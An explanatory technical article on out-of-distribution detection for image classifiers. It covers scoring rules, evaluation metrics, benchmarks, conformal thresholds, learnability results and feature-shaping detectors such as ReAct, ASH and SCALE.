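# Out-of-distribution detection fitted on in-distribution data alone

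## Detecting unfamiliar inputs to a trained classifier

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs to a classifier in use that do not resemble its training data. An image classifier assigns every picture to one of a fixed list of classes, so it mislabels a picture of anything else, often with high probability. A detector runs alongside the classifier and flags such pictures so that a person or a more cautious system can take over. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID), and inputs from any other distribution are called OOD inputs, or outliers. In the standard form of the task, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) set out in *OpenOOD v1.5*, an outlier is an image whose true class is missing from the list, so a blurry picture of a dog is still ID if dogs are one of the classes.

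ImageNet, the standard dataset for image recognition, has a thousand classes, but none for the Denison barb, a small freshwater fish. Its validation set nevertheless includes a photograph of one, labelled "electric ray". Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) use this photograph in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* to illustrate how they collected 655 validation images of things for which ImageNet has no class. People made this mistake, but a network can make it too. Suppose a classifier has only three classes, electric ray, goldfish and tench, and someone shows it a Denison barb.

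### From picture to logits

All the layers of the network except the last, together known as the backbone, turn the picture into a list of numbers, the features (or activations). ResNet-50, a convolutional network common in this literature, produces 2,048 of them. The last layer is linear and turns the features into one number per class, the logit. For class c it has a vector of weights w_c and a constant b_c, and the logit is

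ℓ_c = w_c · z + b_c,

where z is the vector of features. Say the fish network has only two features, the barb gives z = (3, 1), and the constants are zero. With weights (1, 2) for the electric ray, (0.5, 0.5) for the goldfish and (0, 1) for the tench, the logits are 5, 2 and 1.

The softmax function converts logits to probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. Here e⁵ + e² + e¹ ≈ 158.5, so the probabilities are about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, and the classifier gives the barb a 94% probability of being an electric ray. The formula makes this kind of error easy because the three probabilities must add up to 1, which leaves no room for "none of these", and because the exponential grows so fast that a modest lead in the logits becomes a large lead in probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution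 Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, under a mild condition on the weights, multiplying almost any input by a large enough factor brings a ReLU network's top probability arbitrarily close to 1. ReLU units let positive numbers through and set negative ones to zero. Once the input has been scaled up far enough, the network is a linear function of the scaling factor, so the gaps between the logits grow without limit. The theorem does not apply directly to images because pixel values have a maximum.

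### Three scores

A detector computes an OOD score for each input, and by the usual convention a low score suggests an outlier. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write the three basic scores side by side as functions of the logits:

- maximum softmax probability: max_c exp(ℓ_c) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)
- maximum logit: max_c ℓ_c
- energy score: log Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

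The table gives all three for the barb and for a photograph of a real electric ray with logits of 10, 7 and 6.

| Photograph | Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denison barb (unknown class) | 5, 2, 1 | 0.936 | 5 | 5.066 |
| Electric ray (known class) | 10, 7, 6 | 0.936 | 10 | 10.066 |

These numbers are contrived, but they show that the softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the other two scores by 5. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) show that the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. (They define energy with the opposite sign, as in physics, and use its negative as the score.) Both terms tend to be high for ID inputs, so the subtraction loses some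 of the evidence. In a similar example from a real network trained on everyday objects, the top probability was 1.0 for an ID picture and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

The argument for using the maximum logit depends more on the number of classes. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, point out that ImageNet has many classes that look alike. Given an ordinary image of a dog, a network may spread its probability over several breeds, and the low maximum probability then makes a known animal look like an outlier. A large logit for a similar class does not reduce the largest logit.

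The maximum softmax probability is still useful for detection, because detection depends only on the ordering of the scores. The noise images in Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiment averaged 91%, but they still mostly scored lower than real digits did.

### The threshold and two measures of success

The detector accepts an input if its score is at least a threshold t and flags it as an outlier otherwise. Choosing t requires no outliers. Liu and colleagues use ID data to set it at a value where the detector accepts a high fraction of ID inputs. But one cannot tell from ID data alone how many outliers the detector will also accept.

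Researchers usually report two metrics. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random in-distribution (ID) input scores higher than a random outlier. It requires no threshold, and it is 50% for random guessing and 100% for a perfect detector. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of outliers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

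In an example with ten photographs, five show known fish, with scores 9.1, 8.4, 7.6, 6.9 and 5.2, and five show unknown fish, with scores 8.0, 4.8, 4.1, 3.5 and 3.0. There are 25 ways to pair a known fish with an unknown one. The known fish at 9.1 and 8.4 each score higher than all five unknown fish, and the other three each score higher than four. The known fish therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 88%. For FPR95, the threshold t has to accept at least 95% of the known fish. With only five, that means accepting all of them, so t = 5.2. This threshold also accepts one of the five unknown fish, the one at 8.0, so FPR95 is 20%.

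If the lowest-scoring known fish scored 2.0 instead of 5.2, AUROC would drop to 72%, but FPR95 would jump to 100%, because a threshold low enough to accept that fish would also accept every outlier. On a test set of 10,000 ID images, the threshold can reject the 500 lowest-scoring images, so a single unusual image would not cause such a jump. FPR95 would still depend heavily on the lowest-scoring ID images.

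Papers define the second measure, FPR@95, inconsistently. In the definition above, *positive* means ID, and Liu and colleagues and Rozumnyi and colleagues use it the same way. Zhang and colleagues call outliers the positive class. Taken literally, their FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers, which for the original ten fish would be 60%, not 20%. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, also calls outliers the positive class but measures FPR@95 with 95% of the ID data correctly classified. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) traces both conventions through papers that cite one another and switch between them without explanation. AUROC does not have this problem because swapping the two classes and reversing the sign of the score gives the same number, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note.

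### Adding a detector or retraining the network

All three basic scores are post-hoc detectors, which can be added to a trained network without retraining it. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, list low computational overhead and easy integration into existing systems among the advantages of post-hoc detectors. The classifier's accuracy also stays the same.

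Retraining the network can improve detection further. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low-confidence answers on noise images. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a network to give high energy scores to training images and low ones to images from a huge web collection. Averaged over six outlier datasets, its FPR95 fell to 3.3%, compared with 33.0% for the energy score on the untouched network and 51.0% for the maximum softmax probability. However, that method needs a large supply of outliers. Zhang and colleagues did not try any such method on the full ImageNet, partly because they had difficulty finding training outliers that did not overlap with the test outliers.

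Some methods retrain the classifier on in-distribution data alone, with mixed results. One of them, LogitNorm, beat every post-hoc detector that Zhang and colleagues tested on the small CIFAR-10 dataset, but it did slightly worse than the maximum softmax probability on outliers resembling ImageNet's classes.

### How benchmarks test detectors

To benchmark a detection score, researchers choose one dataset as ID and train a classifier on it, or use one that is already trained. They then mix the ID test images with images from several other datasets, one dataset at a time, and measure how well the score separates the two groups. The most common ID datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, which are small colour pictures in 10 and 100 classes respectively. ImageNet-1K, the version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes,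 has about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images.

The outlier datasets fall into two groups, near-OOD and far-OOD. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, distinguishes semantic shift, a change in the classes, from covariate shift, a change in how inputs look, such as a new visual style. The first release of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), builds on that distinction. Near-OOD data differ from the ID data only in their classes, while far-OOD data also look plainly different. For the fish classifier, a Denison barb is near-OOD and a handwritten digit is far-OOD.

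OpenOOD is a shared code base and set of data splits, meant to end the practice of every paper choosing its own test. In version 1.5 the main pairings are these:

| ID dataset | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets | Outliers supplied for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 held-out classes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 held-out classes |
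| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 OpenImage-O images |

MNIST consists of handwritten digits, SVHN of house numbers and Places365 of scenes. SSB-hard draws 49,000 images from 980 categories of a larger version of ImageNet, and NINCO is a hand-picked set of 5,879 images. Zhang and colleagues removed images that overlap with the ID classes. For CIFAR-10, they removed 1,203 from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365. Otherwise, when a detector correctly accepted one of these images, the benchmark would count the image as a missed outlier.

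Their AUROC figures for the three basic scores, in per cent, come from a small ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.03 | 90.73 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Maximum logit | 87.52 | 91.10 | 76.46 | 89.57 |
| Energy score | 87.58 | 91.21 | 75.89 | 89.47 |

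The score motivated by the theoretical case against the softmax gains about four points on far-OOD images for ImageNet and almost nothing in the other columns. Near-OOD images are harder to detect throughout this table, but for ImageNet this is partly by construction. Its thousand classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues could not sort outliers by meaning, so they grouped them by how hard they were to detect. On CIFAR-100, where they did sort by content, the maximum softmax probability did better on near-OOD images (80.27%) than on far-OOD ones (77.76%).

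Near-OOD inputs remain hard to detect even with newer networks. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 post-hoc detectors on eight classifiers, some of them very large, against their 655 mislabelled ImageNet pictures. The best combination of detector and classifier still accepted 64.4% of the outliers when it accepted 95% of ID images. This is a severe test, since human checkers had already accepted every picture as a member of some ImageNet class. But a classifier used in the field is likely to encounter unknown animals that resemble known ones.

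Many detectors have settings, and several earlier papers chose them using the test images themselves. OpenOOD instead supplies separate ID and outlier images for tuning, and keeps the candidate settings that give the highest AUROC on them. The tuning outliers share no classes with the test outliers, which is an improvement. But they come from the same collections as some of the test images, so anyone tuning on them knows more about the test outliers than a user would know in practice about the outliers they will encounter.

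The three basic scores, as given here, have nothing to tune, and the threshold needs only ID data. Most stronger post-hoc detectors do have settings to tune. Many of them rely on feature shaping, which changes the features by a fixed rule before the score is computed, and Guglielmo and Masana observe that such methods typically need an outlier dataset for tuning. Someone who runs a fish classifier on a river survey has the training photographs but no pictures of the unknown species the survey will encounter, and outliers gathered from elsewhere may be the wrong kind. The question is how much of a detector that person can fit from the training distribution alone, and how much worse it will do than one tuned on outliers.

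## What in-distribution samples can and cannot guarantee

"Calibrating" a detector can mean setting its threshold, setting its parameters or choosing which detector to use. The energy score needs only a threshold. A detector that caps large features before computing that score also needs a parameter, the value of the cap. The person running the river survey also has to choose between the two detectors.

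Photographs of known fish are enough to set the threshold, but not to set the parameters or choose a detector. Those choices affect how many unknown fish the detector catches at a given rate of false alarms, and that number depends on what the unknown fish look like.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe a way to set the threshold that works for any score. They split the ID data in two, train the score on one part, and compute the scores of the n samples in the other part, the calibration set. The conformal p-value of a new input is then

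p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or below the input's score) / (n + 1).

The detector flags the input if p is at most the chosen limit on the false-alarm rate, which is the share of ID inputs it flags.

With 999 calibration photographs and a limit of 5%, the detector flags a photograph when at most 49 calibration scores are at or below its own, because (1 + 49)/1,000 = 0.05. This means it flags any photograph that scores below the 50th-lowest calibration score. When the score of a new photograph of a known fish is ranked with the 999 calibration scores, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places. The lowest 50 places lead to a flag, so the false-alarm rate is 5%, or less if scores can tie. With only 19 calibration photographs, the detector would flag a new one only if it scored below all of them, and with fewer than 19 it could never flag anything at this limit.

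This works even with a poor score. It requires only that the calibration inputs and the new ID input be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Training photographs are not exchangeable with new ones, because the network's weights were fitted to them and it tends to give them higher scores. A threshold taken from those scores would be too high and would flag more than 5% of new photographs of known fish. Tuning the detector's parameters on the calibration photographs can cause the same problem.

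The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets, and Bates and colleagues warn that an unlucky set can give a higher false-alarm rate. With 999 photographs and no ties, the actual rate has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points around 5%, and with 99 photographs, about 2.2 points. Bates and colleagues therefore construct stricter p-values, which can catch fewer outliers but keep the false-alarm rate within the limit at every threshold at once for all but a small, chosen fraction of calibration sets.

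Most flags can be wrong even when the limit on false alarms holds. If 100 of 10,000 photographs show unknown fish, a 5% limit allows about 495 false alarms, so at least 83% of the flags would be wrong even if the detector caught all 100. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the share of flags that are wrong by choosing a cut-off based on how many of the p-values are small. The p-values are not independent, because they all use the same calibration set, but Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still limits this share on average. The dependence does invalidate Fisher's method, which tests whether a batch contains any outliers. For large batches three times the size of the calibration set, Fisher's method raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time instead of 5%.

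The guarantee fails if the ID data drift. After heavy rain the water is murky, and photographs of known species may score lower than the calibration photographs did. If the scores follow a bell curve and the murk lowers them by one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 26%. Bates and colleagues define an outlier as anything from a different distribution, so a photograph of a tench in murky water is an outlier and the detector is right to flag it. Under OpenOOD's definition, it is still ID because the classifier has a class for tench. New calibration photographs taken in murky water would restore the guarantee, but someone would first have to confirm that they show known species.

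### The same false-alarm rate, different outliers

A detector that ignores the photograph and returns a random number as its score meets the 5% limit on false alarms exactly, but catches only 5% of outliers. The conformal guarantee holds for this detector just as it does for a good one, so the guarantee gives no information about how many outliers a detector catches.

A better score cannot remove the problem entirely either. Any detector that accepts some inputs could miss every outlier, because the outliers might all score at or above its threshold. For example, ResNet-50 reduces the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 colour picture to 2,048 features, so many different pictures must share the same features. If a picture of an unknown fish has the same features as a picture of a known one, any detector that uses only those features will give both the same score.

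Changing the parameters moves the accepted region, and ID data do not determine where it should go. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, illustrate this with inputs that are single numbers. The ID inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the outliers follow the same curve shifted to mean 2. The detector models the ID data as a bell curve with mean μ and uses the modelled density as its score. The setting that fits the ID data best is μ = 0, but the setting that best detects these outliers is μ = −∞, which amounts to treating larger numbers as more suspicious. The AUROC can be worked out exactly, and adding outliers with mean −2 shows the risk:

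| Setting | AUROC, outliers with mean 2 | AUROC, outliers with mean −2 |
|---|---|---|
| μ = 0 | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| μ → −∞ | 92.1% | 7.9% |

Choosing between these settings from ID samples requires an assumption about where the outliers lie. Fitting the ID data as closely as possible is a cautious choice here, but it can do badly with real features. Li and colleagues modelled the ResNet-50 features of ImageNet as one bell-shaped cluster per class, using the means and covariances of the training features. They then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary together. The model fitted the ID data worse at each step, but it detected outliers better.

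### When detection is impossible and when it is learnable

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no score works against every outlier distribution, even if its designer knows the ID distribution exactly. The proof assumes that the score does not fully determine the input, so that different inputs share a score with more than zero probability. For any such score, some outlier distribution differs from the ID distribution but produces the same distribution of scores. At any threshold, the detector flags the same share of these outliers as of ID inputs, which is no better than guessing.

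To see how the proof works, suppose the ID distribution produces four pictures, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the score is the logarithm of the probability, so B, C and D have the same score. An outlier distribution that produces A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6 has the same distribution of scores as the ID data, so the detector cannot tell the two apart.

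The theorem guarantees that such an outlier distribution exists, but not that it occurs in practice. The outliers in this example are ordinary ID pictures in unusual proportions, and nobody would want a detector to flag any of them. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath think that the outliers in common benchmarks do not overlap with the ID data, because the distribution behind CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number. Without overlap, the true ID density is a perfect score, because it is zero for every outlier. Yet deep generative models, which are networks trained to estimate that density, give house numbers higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 images they were trained on. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath attribute this to estimation error.

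Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) study how well an algorithm can do with a finite sample in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*. The algorithm receives only labelled ID samples and must return a classifier with an extra label for outliers. They fix the set of classifiers it may return and the set of possible pairs of ID and outlier distributions. Detection is learnable in that setting if there is a single algorithm whose error, for every pair, approaches that of the best classifier in the set as the number of ID samples grows, at a rate that does not depend on the pair.

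Overlap usually makes this impossible. Let α be the share of outliers among the inputs. A classifier's overall error is (1 − α) times its error on ID inputs plus α times its error on outliers. An algorithm that sees only ID samples cannot adapt to α, so its error plotted against α is a straight line. The best possible classifier accepts inputs in the overlap when outliers are rare and flags them when outliers are common, so its error follows a bent line, which a straight line cannot match at every α.

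The main results are these, leaving out some technical conditions:

| Outliers that may occur | Learnable from ID samples? |
|---|---|
| Any distribution | No, unless all the available classifiers accept and flag the same inputs |
| Any distribution that does not overlap with the ID data | For a large enough fully connected network, if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite |
| A given set of outlier distributions for each of finitely many ID distributions | If and only if, for each ID distribution, one classifier can be almost the best on the ID data and on all of its outlier distributions at once |
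| Only inputs at more than a fixed distance from every ID input | Yes, if the inputs lie in a closed, bounded region and the ID classes are themselves learnable |

Digital pictures meet the condition in the second row because there are finitely many of them. An algorithm could therefore eventually see almost every picture that the ID distribution is likely to produce and flag the rest. But there are 256 to the power of 150,528 possible colour pictures of the size above, and no real training set comes close to covering the likely ones. For infinitely many inputs, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable when the classifiers have limited capacity, as ordinary neural networks do, and can accept infinitely many inputs and flag any given one.

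The last row is their model of far-OOD detection, and a nearest-neighbour detector shows why detection works there. With enough training samples, almost every new ID input lies close to one of them, while every outlier is at least the fixed distance away. But the theorem concerns distance between inputs, and a photograph of a Denison barb may be closer to a photograph of a goldfish than two goldfish photographs are to each other. Fang and colleagues say that some near-OOD tasks may involve overlap and so may not be learnable, and they leave the theory of near-OOD detection open. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) extends the theory to commonly reported metrics and again finds that detection is possible in some cases and impossible in others.

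Every positive result either restricts which outliers may occur or requires some classifier to do well on all of them. In-distribution samples cannot show whether either condition holds. The negative results concern the worst case over a whole set of outlier distributions, so they do not imply that a given detector will fail on the outliers in a particular application.

### The "wrong questions" criticism

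Li and colleagues also argue that detectors using a trained network's features or logits don't measure the probability that an input comes from another distribution. Feature-based detectors measure whether the input's features are far from those of the training data, and logit-based detectors measure whether the network is unsure which known class to choose. A network trained to tell cars from trucks may never learn what distinguishes a dog from a truck, because the task does not require it.

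In their simplest experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 and used dogs as outliers. The classifier was 95% accurate, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class mean relative to the normal spread of the features, gave an AUROC of 53.7%.

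Logit-based scores also fail in other ways. Many ImageNet pictures show several objects, so uncertain predictions are reasonable for them even though they are ID. When Li and colleagues compared only these pictures with ImageNet-OOD, a set of outliers for ImageNet, the AUROC was around 60%. Outliers can also get confident predictions, and pictures of striped textures scored about the same as ID images. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, the average FPR95 of the logit-based scores was over 60%.

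One of their examples is weaker. They trained a language model to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and found an FPR95 above 95% on a second dataset, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so its sentences are not outliers under OpenOOD's definition, and a classifier that handles them correctly should accept them.

Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, to separate ID images from outliers using the features of both. They treat its remaining error as irreducible for any detector based on those features. Even for a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data, this error was over 5% on ImageNet-OOD. The best ordinary detector did worse than the oracle, and much of the gap came from unhelpful features. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more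 than ten points on average. But finding those directions required outlier data, and the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

The oracle may understate or overstate how well a detector could do. It is linear, so a more flexible classifier might separate features that it cannot, and "irreducible" is too strong a word for its error. It may also perform better than any detector could without training on the outliers. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) points out that a detector fitted on one outlier dataset may learn to recognise that dataset rather than novelty, and that a test on other images from the same dataset will not reveal this. Li and colleagues tested their oracle this way, so part of the gap between it and ordinary detectors may come from quirks of the outlier datasets.

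Most published responses qualify the criticism or work around it. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) calls its findings complementary to the criticism and reports a similar gap on other benchmarks between an oracle and detectors fitted without outlier data. But it attributes one very poor result to an error in the benchmark, which had included a class from the training data among the outliers. Correcting the error raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%.

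Researchers also disagree about epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from having too little data to know which model is right. Many expect it to be high for outliers. Li and colleagues object that it shrinks as ID data accumulate, even though outliers can still occur, and in their experiment a Bayesian classifier got worse at detection as its training set grew. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, found that Bayesian scores beat their non-Bayesian counterparts on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 5,000 training samples or fewer. This fits the objection, which predicts that the advantage fades with more data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) cites the criticism but still uses outlier detection to compare measures of epistemic uncertainty, and *probly* (2026) describes this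 as a standard task, but neither rebuts the criticism.

The criticism establishes that a classifier's features may lack the information needed to detect an outlier, but how often they do has to be measured. The energy score reaches an AUROC of 89% on far-OOD images for ImageNet, which shows that features learned for classification often do carry this information, even though nobody trained the network to detect outliers. Li and colleagues accept that pre-training on many classes generally helps.

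### The assumption behind a score

If p(x) is the density of ID inputs and q(x) that of outliers, Bayes' rule implies that the probability of x being an outlier depends on x only through the ratio q(x)/p(x). The best possible score is therefore p(x)/q(x), which requires q. Zhang and Wischik's *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* defends such likelihood ratios as a principled method, where others had seen them as a patch for density scores that failed. Using p(x) alone assumes that q is constant, so that outliers are spread evenly over all possible inputs. This assumption depends on how one represents the input, since, as Li and colleagues note, a change of coordinates alters p(x) but not the ratio.

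One can also start from a score and work out which outliers it suits. In the example with single numbers, the score with μ → −∞ is optimal if the outliers follow the ID curve shifted to the right by any amount, and the score with μ = 0 is optimal if they follow a wider bell curve around zero. Anyone who chooses one of these scores is implicitly assuming one kind of outlier.

Every detector fitted on ID data alone relies on an assumption about outliers. For OptFS, which derives its shaping rule from ID samples, the assumption is about the outliers' features. For SHOT, which tunes detectors on held-out training classes, it is that real outliers behave like those classes. Detectors trained with real outlier samples also need an assumption. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with an outlier class made up of cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans, which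 resemble cups, as outliers, but did badly on hamsters and mice.

ID samples cannot confirm such an assumption, so it has to be tested on real outliers, preferably of several kinds. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* recommends testing fitted detectors on an outlier dataset that played no part in the fitting. Even when a method's formula uses no outliers, its designers may have tried several assumptions and kept the one that did best on a benchmark. In that case, the benchmark's outliers helped choose the detector, and only outliers from elsewhere can show how well it works.

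## Shaping rules tuned on outlier data

A feature-shaping detector changes the features before it computes its score, which is usually the energy score. When the shaping rule treats each feature separately and in the same way, it multiplies a feature of value z by θ(z), the shaping multiplier. The classifier can still use the original features once the detector has accepted an input, so shaping need not reduce classification accuracy.

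Most of these rules fit on one line, but each leaves at least one number open.

### Clipping large features

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, cap every feature at a limit c:

ReAct(z) = min(z, c).

The multiplier is 1 for features up to c and c/z for a larger feature z, which clips it to c. The reason for clipping comes from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Over many ID images, the average value was nearly the same for every feature. Over plant and animal photographs from iNaturalist, used as outliers, the averages varied widely and a few were very high. Such features can raise the logits and make the network overconfident, and clipping removes more from outliers than from ID inputs. On iNaturalist, clipping cut the FPR95 of the energy score from 55.7% to 20.4%.

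They also give a mathematical model in which outlier features have a wider spread and a longer right tail than ID features. For a bell curve centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, clipping at c = 1 lowers the average feature by 0.04. If the standard deviation doubles, clipping lowers the average by 0.20. If the curve instead has a longer right tail, with their example skewness of −0.4, clipping lowers the average by 0.14.

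The step from features to logits is less secure because it assumes that the weights of each class add up to a positive number. The justification is that adding a constant to all weights leaves the probabilities unchanged. But it also adds a multiple of the summed features to every logit, which changes the energy score. Sun and colleagues note that their experiments do not need the assumption.

They suggest that the large features come from batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network using means and variances from the training data. When they recomputed these statistics on a batch of outliers, the large features disappeared and the AUROC on iNaturalist rose to 99.6%, compared with 96.2% for ReAct and 90.0% for the plain energy score. But networks with other kinds of normalisation also showed irregular outlier features, and ReAct helped there too, so batch normalisation cannot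 be the whole explanation.

The open setting is c. Sun and colleagues set it to a percentile of the ID features, which turns the question into which percentile to use. Their results for ImageNet, averaged over four outlier datasets, show how much depends on the answer:

| Percentile of ID features | Limit c | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | ∞ | 58.4% | 86.2% |
| 99 | 2.25 | 44.6% | 90.5% |
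| 95 | 1.50 | 35.4% | 92.4% |
| 90 | 1.00 | 31.4% | 93.0% |
| 80 | 0.72 | 41.5% | 89.5% |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.6% | 74.1% |

Clipping at the 65th percentile does more harm than good. In-distribution data determine the clipping threshold c for any chosen percentile, but they do not show that the 90th percentile works better than the 65th.

Kong and Li's BFAct (2023) replaces the sharp corner at c with a smooth curve. It borrows the Butterworth filter from signal processing, whose standard formula gives the multiplier

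θ(z) = 1 / √(1 + (z/c)^(2N)).

BFAct has two settings, c and the order N. Features well below c hardly change. With N = 1, large features level off at c, much as in ReAct. With N = 2, the shaped value peaks at z = c and then falls, so a very large feature ends up smaller than a moderate one.

### Suppressing small features as well

VRA, short for variational rectified activation, starts from an optimisation problem. Xu, Lian and colleagues (2023) look for a shaping function g that makes the average shaped feature as high as possible for ID inputs and as low as possible for outliers, with a penalty for moving features far from their original values. Let p(z) and q(z) be the densities of a feature's values among ID inputs and outliers. If the penalty is the squared change averaged over ID features, setting the derivative to zero gives

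g(z) = z + λ(1 − q(z)/p(z)),

where a larger λ means a weaker penalty. With λ = 0.5, the function lowers a value by 0.5 if it is twice as common among outliers as among ID inputs, and raises it by 0.5 if it never occurs among outliers.

This solution contains q, which is unknown before the detector is in use. VRA approximates it with a simple rule in three pieces. In the version called VRA+, a feature becomes

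- 0 if z < α,
- z + γ if α ≤ z ≤ β,
- β if z > β.

The rule removes low feature values, amplifies intermediate ones and clips high ones. Its settings are α, β and γ. When α and γ are both 0, it reduces to ReAct for non-negative features.

### Pruning and rescaling

The rules so far treat a feature of 0.8 the same way in every picture. In ASH, short for activation shaping, the treatment depends on the picture's other features. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set the lowest p per cent of each input's features to zero. Let s₁ be the sum of the features before this pruning, s₂ the sum afterwards and n the number of features that survive. There are three variants:

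- ASH-P leaves the surviving features as they are.
- ASH-B replaces each of them with s₁/n, so they all become equal.
- ASH-S multiplies each of them by exp(s₁/s₂).

They argue that large networks produce far more detailed features than classification requires. When they removed 90% of ResNet-50's features, its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 76.1% to 75.0%. This shows that many features are redundant for classification, but it does not explain why removing them should help to detect outliers.

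SCALE keeps the rescaling from ASH-S and drops the pruning. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, multiply the whole feature vector by exp(s₁/s₂) and use the percentile p only to compute s₂. They argue that ASH-S works because of the rescaling and that the pruning hurts its performance. The ratio s₁/s₂ is large when an input's features are fairly even, because the small ones then make up much of the total. It is close to 1 when a few large features dominate, as they often do in outliers.

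An invented example shows the effect. Picture A has the features (0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2, 3.0), with one outsized value, and picture B has the more even features (0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5). Suppose every weight of some class is 1 and its constant is 0, so its logit is the sum of the features, which is 6 for both pictures. The limit for ReAct is c = 1, and the other rules use p = 50, which puts three features in each half.

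| Rule | Shaped features of A | Logit of A | Logit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2, 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| ReAct | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| ASH-P | 0, 0, 0, 0.8, 1.2, 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| ASH-S | 0, 0, 0, 2.66, 3.98, 9.96 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| SCALE | 0.66, 1.00, 1.66, 2.66, 3.98, 9.96 | 19.9 | 26.9 |

The ratio s₁/s₂ is 6/5 for A and 6/4 for B, so the factors are e^1.2 ≈ 3.32 and e^1.5 ≈ 4.48. The unshaped logits do not separate the two pictures. ReAct gives A the lower logit by reducing its largest feature, and SCALE does so by enlarging B's logit more. Pruning alone gives A the higher logit, which is the wrong order, and ASH-S corrects this by rescaling.

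Real weights differ from feature to feature, and pruning helps somewhat on real data. ASH-P lowered the energy score's FPR95 from 58.4% to 50.3% on ResNet-50, averaged over the same four outlier datasets as ReAct's results. ASH-B and ASH-S lowered it to about 23%, so most of their improvement came from changing the surviving features.

Djurisic and colleagues also tried replacing the values of the surviving features with random numbers between 0 and 10. With 65% of the features pruned, FPR95 was 45.4%, which suggests that knowing which of an input's features are strongest, even without their values, helps to identify outliers. Their claim that this random variant consistently beats simple baselines holds for AUROC but not always for FPR95, which was 59.4% with 90% pruned, slightly worse than the energy score's.

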